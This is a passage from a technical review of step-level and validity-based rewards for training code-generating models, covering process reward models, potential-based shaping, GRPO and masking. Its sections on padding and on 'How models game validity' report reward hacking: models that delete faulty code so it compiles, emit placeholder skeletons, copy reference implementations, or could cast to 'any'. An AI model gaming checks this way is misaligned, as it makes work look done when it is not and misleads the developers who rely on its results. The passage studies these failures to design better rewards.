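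Extra training may also partly explain the better start. The process reward model began as the value model from the finished baseline run, and none of the comparisons starts from that value model without the line labels.

The reward model consistently helped with programs longer than 100 tokens, but made no difference or did slight harm with shorter ones.

### Reward for padding

A line earns a positive reward if the prefix is still recoverable after it, whether or not the line is useful. A model could therefore raise its score by writing more lines if the rewards were simply summed. Dai and colleagues divide the sum by T to prevent this. They also label comments 0, because these are easier to write than correct code.

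These safeguards weaken the incentive without removing it. A failing program with 5 lines at +1 and 15 at −1 averages −0.5. Adding 20 comments would raise the average to −0.25. Adding 20 harmless statements at the top, such as unused variables, would raise it to +0.25, because each scores +1. At λ = 0.25, those statements would increase the reward by about 0.19. That is much less than the reward of 1 for passing, but on a task it can't solve, the model can increase its reward only by padding.

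### Rewriting one line at a time

*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels lines of code without sampling completions. Its system, PRLCoder, starts from the correct solutions that come with MBPP and labels every line in them positive. A teacher model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, rewrites one line, either to change what it does or to try to preserve it. PRLCoder leaves the rest of the solution unchanged and runs the tests, labeling the new line positive if they pass and negative if they fail.

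These labels measure whether a line works with one particular continuation. A pass proves that the prefix is recoverable, since the remaining lines complete it correctly. A failure proves much less. Suppose the teacher changes the first line in the body of `maxOf` to this:

```ts
  let largest: number = xs[0];
```

The later lines still refer to `best`, so the program fails and the new line gets a negative label, even though it is a good way to begin.

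The reward model recognised 84% of the positive lines in the test data but only 65% of the negative ones. Ye and colleagues then used it to train CodeT5+, a model with 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards:

| Training | MBPP, one attempt | MBPP, 80 attempts | HumanEval, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 18.0% | 60.3% | 12.5% |
| Reward for the finished program only | 20.1% | 57.9% | 13.2% |
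| PRLCoder | 18.7% | 63.8% | 13.6% |

The middle row is the simplest of several outcome rewards they tried. They claim that process supervision significantly surpasses outcome supervision. The MBPP results support this claim for 10 or 80 attempts per task, but not for one.

### Later work on noisy labels

Much of the research since then has tried to make sampled labels more reliable, mostly in mathematics. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with human judgements of where a solution first goes wrong. On problems that the completing model rarely solved, the labels tended to place the first error too early, because the model failed even when the steps so far were correct. The labels could also place the error too late, when the model repaired a mistake and still reached the right answer.

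If the label is meant to measure recoverability, only the early placement is a mistake. When a model repairs an error, that shows the error was repairable. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) counts these cases as false positives because its labels are meant to measure whether the step itself is correct. A developer has to choose between recoverability and step correctness before borrowing a correction from mathematics.

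Ding and colleagues use a correction that suits both. They divide the success rate from a prefix by the model's success rate on the whole problem, and cap the result at 1. If a model solves a task 10% of the time from scratch and 5% of the time from a given prefix, the prefix scores 0.5 rather than 0.05. The correction can't be used on tasks the model never solves, because it would require dividing by zero.

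Counting successful completions also gives more information than checking whether any succeeded. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models the number of successes as binomial and finds that positive labels based on few successes are the least reliable. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, the estimated rate is about 9% for a prefix with one pass in 20 completions and about 5% for a prefix with none. The rule used by Dai's team gives these two prefixes opposite labels. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) uses a threshold instead of accepting any success, combines several completion models, and starts the binary search at a point that depends on the problem's difficulty.

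For code, *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats each function as a step, since a long program can have hundreds of lines. It prompts the model to write the main function first and its helpers afterwards. It also adjusts the sampled scores during training. After each update, it tests the reward model on finished programs, where unit tests give reliable labels, and changes the scores of the partial programs in the direction that would have reduced the reward model's error.

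They used the result to pick the best of eight programs, not for reinforcement learning. With OpenAI's o4-mini, this solved 80.9% of 131 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 77.1% for o4-mini alone. A reward model that scored only finished programs reached 79.4%, and leaving out the score correction gave 80.2%. The full method therefore solved two more problems than the first of these variants and one more than the second.

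*Beyond Binary* (2026) uses no step labels and gives a finished program partial credit for each test it passes. This needs no extra completions, but it doesn't show which line caused a failure.

### How the labels compare with validity labels

| | Validity check | Sampled completions | One rewritten line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | one parse or compilation per prefix | up to 20 completions and test runs per tested prefix | one line from a teacher and one test run |
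| False alarms | none, if the checker is complete and every correct program is valid | frequent when the model rarely solves the task | whenever the old continuation doesn't fit the new line |
| Missed errors | every unrecoverable prefix that is still valid | only when a wrong program passes the tests | only when a wrong program passes the tests |
| Depends on | the language rules | the completing model and the tests | the teacher, the reference solution and the tests |

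Sampling completions takes far more compute than running a syntax or type check. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports using about 23,040 GPU hours to sample eight completions at each of nearly a million steps in mathematical solutions, or roughly 83 seconds of GPU time per step. For code, running the tests takes additional time. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM -RF*, trained a model to predict the results of new unit tests without running them. Using such predictions on completions would save time, but a predicted pass would not prove that the prefix is recoverable.

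Weak tests matter more for sampled completions than for a single program, because one incorrect completion that passes is enough to make a prefix look recoverable. Suppose a prefix has no correct completion, but each sampled completion has a 2% chance of passing the tests. With 20 completions, at least one passes about 33% of the time. Drawing more completions makes this error more frequent, though it also makes it less likely that a recoverable prefix is judged unrecoverable. Dai and colleagues consider it improbable that incorrect code passes all of a problem's tests, but Ye and colleagues found that MBPP's three tests per task let faulty lines through, and added more tests.

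The labels also depend on the model that writes the completions. As it improves, it finds correct completions for prefixes it used to fail on, so their labels change from −1 to +1 even though the code is the same. Labels from an early stage of training therefore go out of date, while validity labels change only if the language changes.

### Running the validity check first

If a validity check proves that no correct program can start with the first v lines, the developer can label line v and every later line −1 without sampling completions for them, and search only the lines before v.

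Suppose a 32-line program has a type error on line 9, but its first eight lines are sound and half of their completions pass. The ordinary search uses 80 completions, all certain to fail, to reject the prefixes ending at lines 16, 12, 10 and 9, and about two more to accept the prefix ending at line 8. If the type checker runs first, the developer can go straight to line 8. One passing completion there, which takes two attempts on average, settles all the labels.

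Type errors can't shorten the search for most failing programs, since only 21% of those in the TypeScript experiments of Mündler and colleagues did not compile. Even in a program that doesn't compile, the first unrecoverable line may come well before the type error, and the search still has to find it among the remaining lines.

The shortcut also requires that a failed check prove the prefix cannot be completed correctly. Python programs run despite type errors, so in Python only a prefix that can no longer parse meets this requirement. A checker that rejects calls to functions defined later would be especially harmful when programs are written with the main function first, as Zhang and colleagues ask. It would mark nearly the whole program as bad, and the label would never be corrected because no completions would be sampled. The developer can guard against this by sampling completions for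 a small share of the rejected prefixes anyway. If any completion passes the tests, the check was wrong to reject that prefix.

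## Rewarding a model for valid prefixes

A validity check doesn't need sampled completions or tests, so it could supply a step reward with far less computation than Dai and colleagues' labels require. What the model learns from it depends on how the trainer scores passes and failures.

### What each design pays

The simplest design pays a bonus for every line that leaves the prefix valid. Others charge a penalty at the first dead end, or wait for the finished program and grade how far it got. Potential-based shaping pays for changes in a score attached to each prefix, and masking keeps invalid code out of the training samples altogether. This table shows the total reward for four programs, with 1 for passing the tests except where the grades set their own scale:

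| Design | Correct, 5 lines | Valid but wrong, 30 lines | Dead end at line 9 of 30 | Valid but trivial, 2 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.1 per valid line | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Penalty of 0.5 at the first dead end | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Graded outcome | 1 | −0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Potential-based shaping | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masking during training | 1 | 0 | cannot occur | 0 |

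With the per-line bonus, a wrong program of 30 lines earns twice as much as a correct one of 5, and any valid program longer than 15 lines earns more than the correct one. A model trained on this reward would learn to add harmless lines. Reducing the bonus to 0.01 per line only raises the length a wrong program needs to earn more than the correct one, to 106 lines. Dividing the bonus by the number of lines caps it, but padding at the top of a program still raises the share of valid lines, as it does with learned process rewards.

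This mistake also occurs in practice. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, add up several rewards at every token, including one from a modified SynCode checker that flags tokens the grammar forbids. They list length bias among the problems for future work.

The penalty and the grades don't reward length, but they can reward a trivial program more than a real attempt at a hard task. Suppose a real attempt passes the tests 10% of the time and reaches a dead end 30% of the time. With the penalty, its average reward is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, while a trivial two-line program gets 0. With the grades, the real attempt averages −0.38 and the trivial program gets −0.3.

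*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives a program +1 if it passes all tests, −0.3 if it fails a test, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it does not compile. When there are no tests, it gives +1 for compiling and −1 otherwise, so a trivial program that compiles gets the top score. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same four grades.

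Partial credit is meant for tasks where almost no programs pass. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) reports that the most common failures in its runs were nearly right programs, such as ones that computed a value but never printed it. A pass-or-fail reward scores these the same as programs with syntax errors, so *SecureCodeRL* gives partial credit for intermediate milestones. But *Beyond Binary* warns that partial credit can misguide training unless the trainer calibrates it carefully.

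### Shaping that leaves the best program unchanged

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add step rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The developer gives each prefix s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A step from s to s′ then earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount, a factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a program with prefixes s₀, s₁, …, s_T earns

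(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain in the sum. If the developer sets the potential of every finished program to 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). All programs for a task start from the same prefix, so this total is the same for all of them, and the tests alone determine which program gets the highest reward. With a smaller γ, the terms still cancel once each is discounted.

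The per-line bonus is potential-based shaping without the deduction at the end of the program. Let Φ(s) be 0.1 times the number of valid lines in s. With the deduction, the model gains 3.0 while writing the wrong 30-line program and loses 3.0 when the program ends, because the potential drops to 0. For the correct 5-line program, it gains and loses 0.5 and keeps the reward of 1 for passing.

*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) applies the same formula to an agent that edits existing code. The potential falls with each compiler or type-checker diagnostic, and rises with the safety of a planned edit and the tool's confidence that it has found the right code location. In one example, a step removes three diagnostics and raises the safety score by 1 and the confidence by 0.24. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the step's reward is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024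 = 1.924. An agent that introduces an error and then fixes it gains no reward overall, whereas if only fixes were rewarded, it could gain more by repeating the cycle.

Here too, the potential needs to be reset at the end. Otherwise, an agent that deletes a function along with its three diagnostics keeps the 1.5, which is more than a reward of 1 for solving the task. Zhang also adds a separate penalty for failed tool calls and notes that it may change the best policy.

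### What it is worth to locate the dead end

If shaping leaves the totals alone, it can help only by changing which lines receive the credit or blame. Suppose a model solves a task 40% of the time, and one of its programs has 32 lines with the first dead end at line 9. Trainers usually subtract the average reward, so this program scores 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. Now let the potential be 0.4 for a valid prefix and 0 for a dead end, which roughly matches the reward the model can still expect. The score for each line then depends on how the trainer assigns credit:

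| Method | Lines 1 to 8 | Line 9 | Lines 10 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Shaping, each line credited with all later rewards | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Shaping, each line credited with its own reward | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

In the second row, shaping only removes noise. Nothing the model wrote after line 9 could affect the result, so penalizing those 23 lines had no effect on training on average. *BoostAPR* (2026) estimates the size of this noise reduction for program repair. If only 20 of 100 tokens are edits, crediting only those 20 reduces the variance of the training update to a fifth.

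The third row puts the entire penalty on line 9, which is what a developer would want from a precise check. But the same rule works poorly for a program that is valid but wrong. Its potential stays at 0.4 until the end, so the whole −0.4 falls on the last line, however early the mistake was. PPO's value model lets a trainer mix the two rules. Once that model has learned that success is impossible after a dead end, it lowers its estimate at line 9 and shaping adds nothing. Shaping should therefore help most early in training.

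With GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), another common algorithm, shaping may have no effect. GRPO has no value model. It samples several programs for the same task, compares each program's total reward with the group's average, and gives every token in a program the same score. Potential-based rewards add the same constant to each program's total, and subtracting the average cancels it.

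To use an error's location, the trainer has to score tokens separately. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) pool the token rewards from all programs in a group, weight each by the inverse of its program's length, and compare each token's reward with the weighted average. They apply the full penalty for a compiler error to the reported line, and 75%, 50% and 25% of it to lines one, two and three lines away. They point out that these penalties are not potential-based and so could change which program is best. To guard against this, they keep the penalties small relative to the reward for the whole program.

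A penalty applied at a specific place in the code also depends on the checker reporting the right place. For `let best: number = xs;`, the check fails on the line that contains the mistake. In the Rust function with the borrowed header, it fails on the fourth line, although the sensible repair is on the second. A penalty that fades over three lines reaches the second line, but it also penalizes correct code nearby. False rejections are worse, because they teach the model to avoid good code. A checker that rejects calls to functions defined later would train the model not to write such calls, and the habit would remain after the developer removed the checker.

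A simpler use of a proven dead end is to stop generation early. If no completion can pass the tests, the program's reward is already determined, and generating the rest wouldn't change it. When 30% of programs reach a dead end, on average halfway through, stopping there saves about 15% of the generation work.

### Masking during training

Sampling under a grammar mask makes a validity reward unnecessary, because every sample obeys the grammar. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) generates all training samples this way, so their rewards differ only because of what the text means. It computes the training update with the model's unmasked probabilities.

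The reason is clearest when only one token is valid, as in the earlier example where masking raised the probability of `[` from 0.4 to 1. An update based on the masked probability would teach the model nothing at this step, because that probability is already at its maximum. Using the unmasked probability lets the update raise it above 0.4, so the model gradually learns to choose `[` without masking. The drawback is that the update no longer follows the exact gradient for the masked sampler that generated the program.

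This training improved greedy decoding under the mask by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were translation into sign-language glosses, text classification and finding names in text. None involved code, and the reward came from a frozen copy of the model instead of from tests. The mask's distortion of the model's preferences and the checker's false rejections would also carry over into training on code.

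A developer can also apply masks only when the finished model generates code. Mündler and colleagues showed that type masks used this way remove more than half of compile errors in TypeScript without any training. A validity reward is worth using only if it improves on that result.

### Why the signal fades

GRPO scores program k as

A_k = (R_k − μ) / σ,

where R_k is its reward, μ the average reward in the group and σ the standard deviation. (A tiny constant keeps the denominator above zero.) If all programs in a group are valid, a validity reward raises every R_k and μ by the same amount, so no score changes. When 97% of samples are valid and errors are independent, a group of eight is entirely valid with probability 0.97⁸ ≈ 78%.

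| Share of samples that are valid | Groups of eight that show no difference in validity |
|---|---|
| 3% | 78% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 97% | 78% |
| 99% | 92% |

The true shares are usually higher, because invalid samples concentrate on hard tasks and many other tasks have none. The signal is therefore strongest when the rate of invalid samples is moderate, and it soon disappears as training makes them rarer. The first row shows that a check on whole programs is also uninformative when nearly every program fails. A prefix check is more informative in that case, because the programs in a group reach dead ends on different lines.

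Dividing by σ can make a small validity bonus affect training as strongly as a large one. Suppose none of the eight programs passes the tests, seven are valid and one is not, and each valid program earns a bonus b. Because b cancels, the valid programs each score 0.38 and the invalid one scores −2.65, whether b is 0.01 or 1.

The result is different if one program passes, five are valid but fail and two are invalid. With b = 0.1 the scores are 2.63, −0.29 and −0.58, so passing the tests affects the score much more than being valid does. A small bonus therefore has a small effect only on tasks that the model sometimes solves. On tasks it never solves, the bonus is the only signal, and it trains the model to write valid code that doesn't work. A trainer can avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation.

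### Where invalid code is still common

Strong models seldom produce invalid code when writing short programs in popular languages, so the signal matters mainly in other settings, such as strict languages. In the Rust experiments of Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, without feedback, about two thirds of outputs did not compile, though the researchers had removed the easier translation tasks. *Dockerless* (2026) compares coding agents trained on recorded work with and without a functioning environment for each repository. Having the environment clearly helped in Rust, by 7.0 points, and in C, by 13.3. The paper tentatively attributes this to compiler messages, but cautions that results from two languages don't prove it. Because the training was supervised, the comparison shows that compiler output can be useful to learn from, but not that it works as a reward.

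Small models have trouble with unfamiliar libraries. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B write Python programs for robots. On 77 of 80 tasks, the program failed with a Python error before it reached the simulator. The 7B version, which the researchers had not trained, had only 5 such errors. A developer who can run the larger model therefore avoids most of the problem the reward is meant to solve.

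### What training experiments have measured

Judging a validity reward requires two otherwise identical training runs, one with rewards only for passing tests and one that adds a reward for valid prefixes. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on partial code, though a small one would be easy to miss. Training runs that reward a model for writing TypeScript that passes a type check are also hard to find. The existing studies each isolate a related factor.

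*Beyond Execution* (2026) comes closest to a clean comparison, but it covers checks on finished programs. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues trained two diffusion models for code, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder 7B, on hard Python tasks with one kind of reward at a time. The format reward required only that the answer contain some code, and the syntax reward required that the code parse. The static reward was the score from Pylint, a linter that looks for problems such as undefined names and poor style. They counted a task as solved only if three separate samples all passed the tests.

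| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9% | 14.9% | 69.1% | 3.6% |
| Format | 65.2% | 14.0% | 68.3% | 8.1% |
| Syntax | 52.0% | 7.3% | 67.5% | 7.7% |
| Pylint | 67.1% | 15.5% | 70.9% | 4.0% |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 65.7% | 13.8% | 70.3% | 7.5% |

The syntax reward did worse than the format reward in all four columns, although it is stricter. On LiveCodeBench, DiffuCoder scored half as high with the syntax reward as with the test reward, while Dream-Coder scored twice as high. On MBPP, which the table leaves out, the Pylint and test rewards came within one point of each other for both models. In the table, Pylint beat the test reward in all four columns, but by more than two points only for DiffuCoder on HumanEval. That 13.2-point gain may reflect a weak test reward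 more than a good linter, since even the format reward beat the test reward there by 11.3 points. Almost no sample passed the tests during training on these tasks, so the test reward provided little training signal. The table omits the models' scores from before this training, so it doesn't show which rewards improved them.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried mixtures of these rewards. On the hard tasks, the mixtures didn't consistently improve LiveCodeBench results, and some made the programs longer without making more of them correct. Replacing tests with Pylint saved only about 9% of the time per sample, because writing the program takes most of that time.

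Yang and colleagues tested the effect of penalizing individual lines by training Qwen2.5-3B to write small web applications with React, a JavaScript library. Two runs used the same rewards for the whole program, but one also had line penalties and scored tokens separately. In that run, more than 80% of programs compiled by step 40. In the other, which used ordinary GRPO, the compile rate stayed near zero until step 75 and approached 80% only around step 90. Two newer variants of GRPO had the same line penalties but scored whole programs instead of separate tokens. They passed 80% at steps 65 to 70 and ended at similar compile rates to the run with separate token scores, so scoring tokens separately sped up the improvement more than it raised the final rate.

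This is only moderate evidence for validity checks. The line penalties came from the compiler, a linter and a language model that picked the three worst lines, so the compiler's contribution is unknown. Each configuration ran once. No unit tests checked what the applications did, although a vision model that compared screenshots judged the pages from the run with separate token scores to be better.

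*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much locating errors exactly can improve correctness. Its method runs a failing program beside a reference solution, finds the first point where their behavior differs, and updates only the tokens there. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised the pass rate by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 1.5 on MBPP, and took 18% longer. The method locates errors of meaning, which most failing programs contain. Validity checks locate a smaller class of errors, so the potential gain from them is smaller.

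Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues rewarded partial code for validity, but they combined this reward with linter results, test or simulator results and other terms. After training, the number of robot-task programs with Python errors fell from 77 to 11 of 80, and the number that succeeded rose from 0 to 14. The other 55 ran into simulation errors or didn't complete the task. In a separate run on general Python, the pass rate on MBPP rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. The researchers didn't test the effect of removing individual terms, and they say such ablations are needed.

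The older work doesn't fill the gap. In their main results, Dou and colleagues raise the pass rate on their benchmark from 31.7% with ordinary PPO to 36.1%. Their ablations on that benchmark test the effects of starting from partly written solutions and of masking code that the tests never run. The compile grade stays the same throughout, so the ablations don't isolate its effect.

### How models game validity

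Models learn to exploit validity rewards. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to repair C++ programs that did not compile. A larger language model judged whether each repair was genuine or a workaround, such as deleting the faulty code.

| Training | Compiles | Genuine repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Reward for compiling only | 97.0% | 0.9% |
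| Reward for genuine repairs, with a bonus for compiling | 81.9% | 70.8% |

With compilation as the only reward, 96% of the programs that compiled did so because the model had deleted code. The reward worked as specified, but it nearly destroyed the model's ability to repair programs, and the model's score from the judge fell from 49.9% to 0.9%. The judge is imperfect, since it agreed with a panel of five experts only about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but the fall is far too large to be judging error.

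Yang and colleagues saw a similar failure when they relied on the compiler and linter alone. The model learned to write a small, well-formed skeleton with a header and a few input fields, followed by repeated or placeholder text. About 74% of the applications compiled, but such programs displayed a blank page. Quality improved again after they added a language model that judged whether the code did the task.

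Dividing by σ can make such tricks spread quickly. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast code for graphics processors. A 7B model often copied the reference implementation instead of writing its own. When no attempt at new code succeeded, the copies were probably the only samples with a positive reward, and the normalisation reinforced them disproportionately. If one sample in a group of eight has a positive reward and the rest have zero, its normalised score is 2.65, however small the reward. The team switched to a stronger model, and later gave zero reward to any answer that used the library's own operations.

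For a type-check reward, TypeScript offers an easy loophole:

```ts
function maxOf(xs: number[]): number {
  return xs as any;
}
```

The type `any` turns off type checking for a value, so this code compiles even though it returns the whole list. An empty body would fail here because the function is declared to return a number, but it would compile in a function that returns nothing. There seem to be no published reports of models learning to use `any` this way, so this is a prediction. A linter can ban `any`, but it can't ban `return 0;`, which is equally useless here but correct in other programs.

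Sun and colleagues prevent gaming by giving credit for compiling only to repairs that the judge considers genuine. Such a repair earns 0.5, and another 0.5 if it compiles. Requiring repairs to pass the tests instead would achieve little, because a program that passes them has usually compiled already. The bonus would then matter only in languages such as Python and TypeScript, where an ill-typed program can run and pass.

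### Which result would settle the matter

Supporters can point out that a validity check is deterministic, needs no tests, takes little compute and often identifies the exact token that made success impossible. When a small model starts on a strict language, its code may never pass the tests, and the check may be the only way to distinguish one failed attempt from another. A complete checker used for shaping or for stopping early gives this information without changing what the model is ultimately trained to do. For process rewards in general, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) advises grounding the reward in execution and using intermediate signals only for shaping.

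One argument against rewarding validity is that it is only weakly linked to correctness. In the TypeScript experiments described earlier, about four in five failing programs compiled, so a validity reward can't distinguish most failing programs from correct ones. The reward has the most influence on tasks the model can't solve, where the model also gains most from gaming it. The signal disappears as the model improves, and masks and compiler messages can prevent many of the same errors without training.

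The observed gaming rules out validity as the only reward. Whether it helps alongside tests remains open, and four training runs from the same model, on the same tasks and with the same compute, could answer that:

1. tests only;
2. tests plus a penalty if the finished program is invalid;
3. tests plus the same penalty, placed on the token that creates the first dead end;
4. tests only, with a mask during generation.

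The tasks should leave perhaps 30% of the first samples invalid. The comparison should use the share of unseen tasks solved, not the share of programs that compile. If the third run solves more tasks than the first two, locating the dead end helps. If its programs only compile more often, the reward has taught the model to write code that compiles but not to solve more tasks. If the fourth run does as well as the third, a developer who has a fast and complete checker can leave the reward out.

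The expected gains are a few percentage points, so the comparison needs many test tasks and repeated runs. With 1,000 test tasks and pass rates near 50%, the difference between two independent results has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Comparing results task by task reduces this error, but random variation between training runs adds to it, so each of the four runs needs to be repeated several times.
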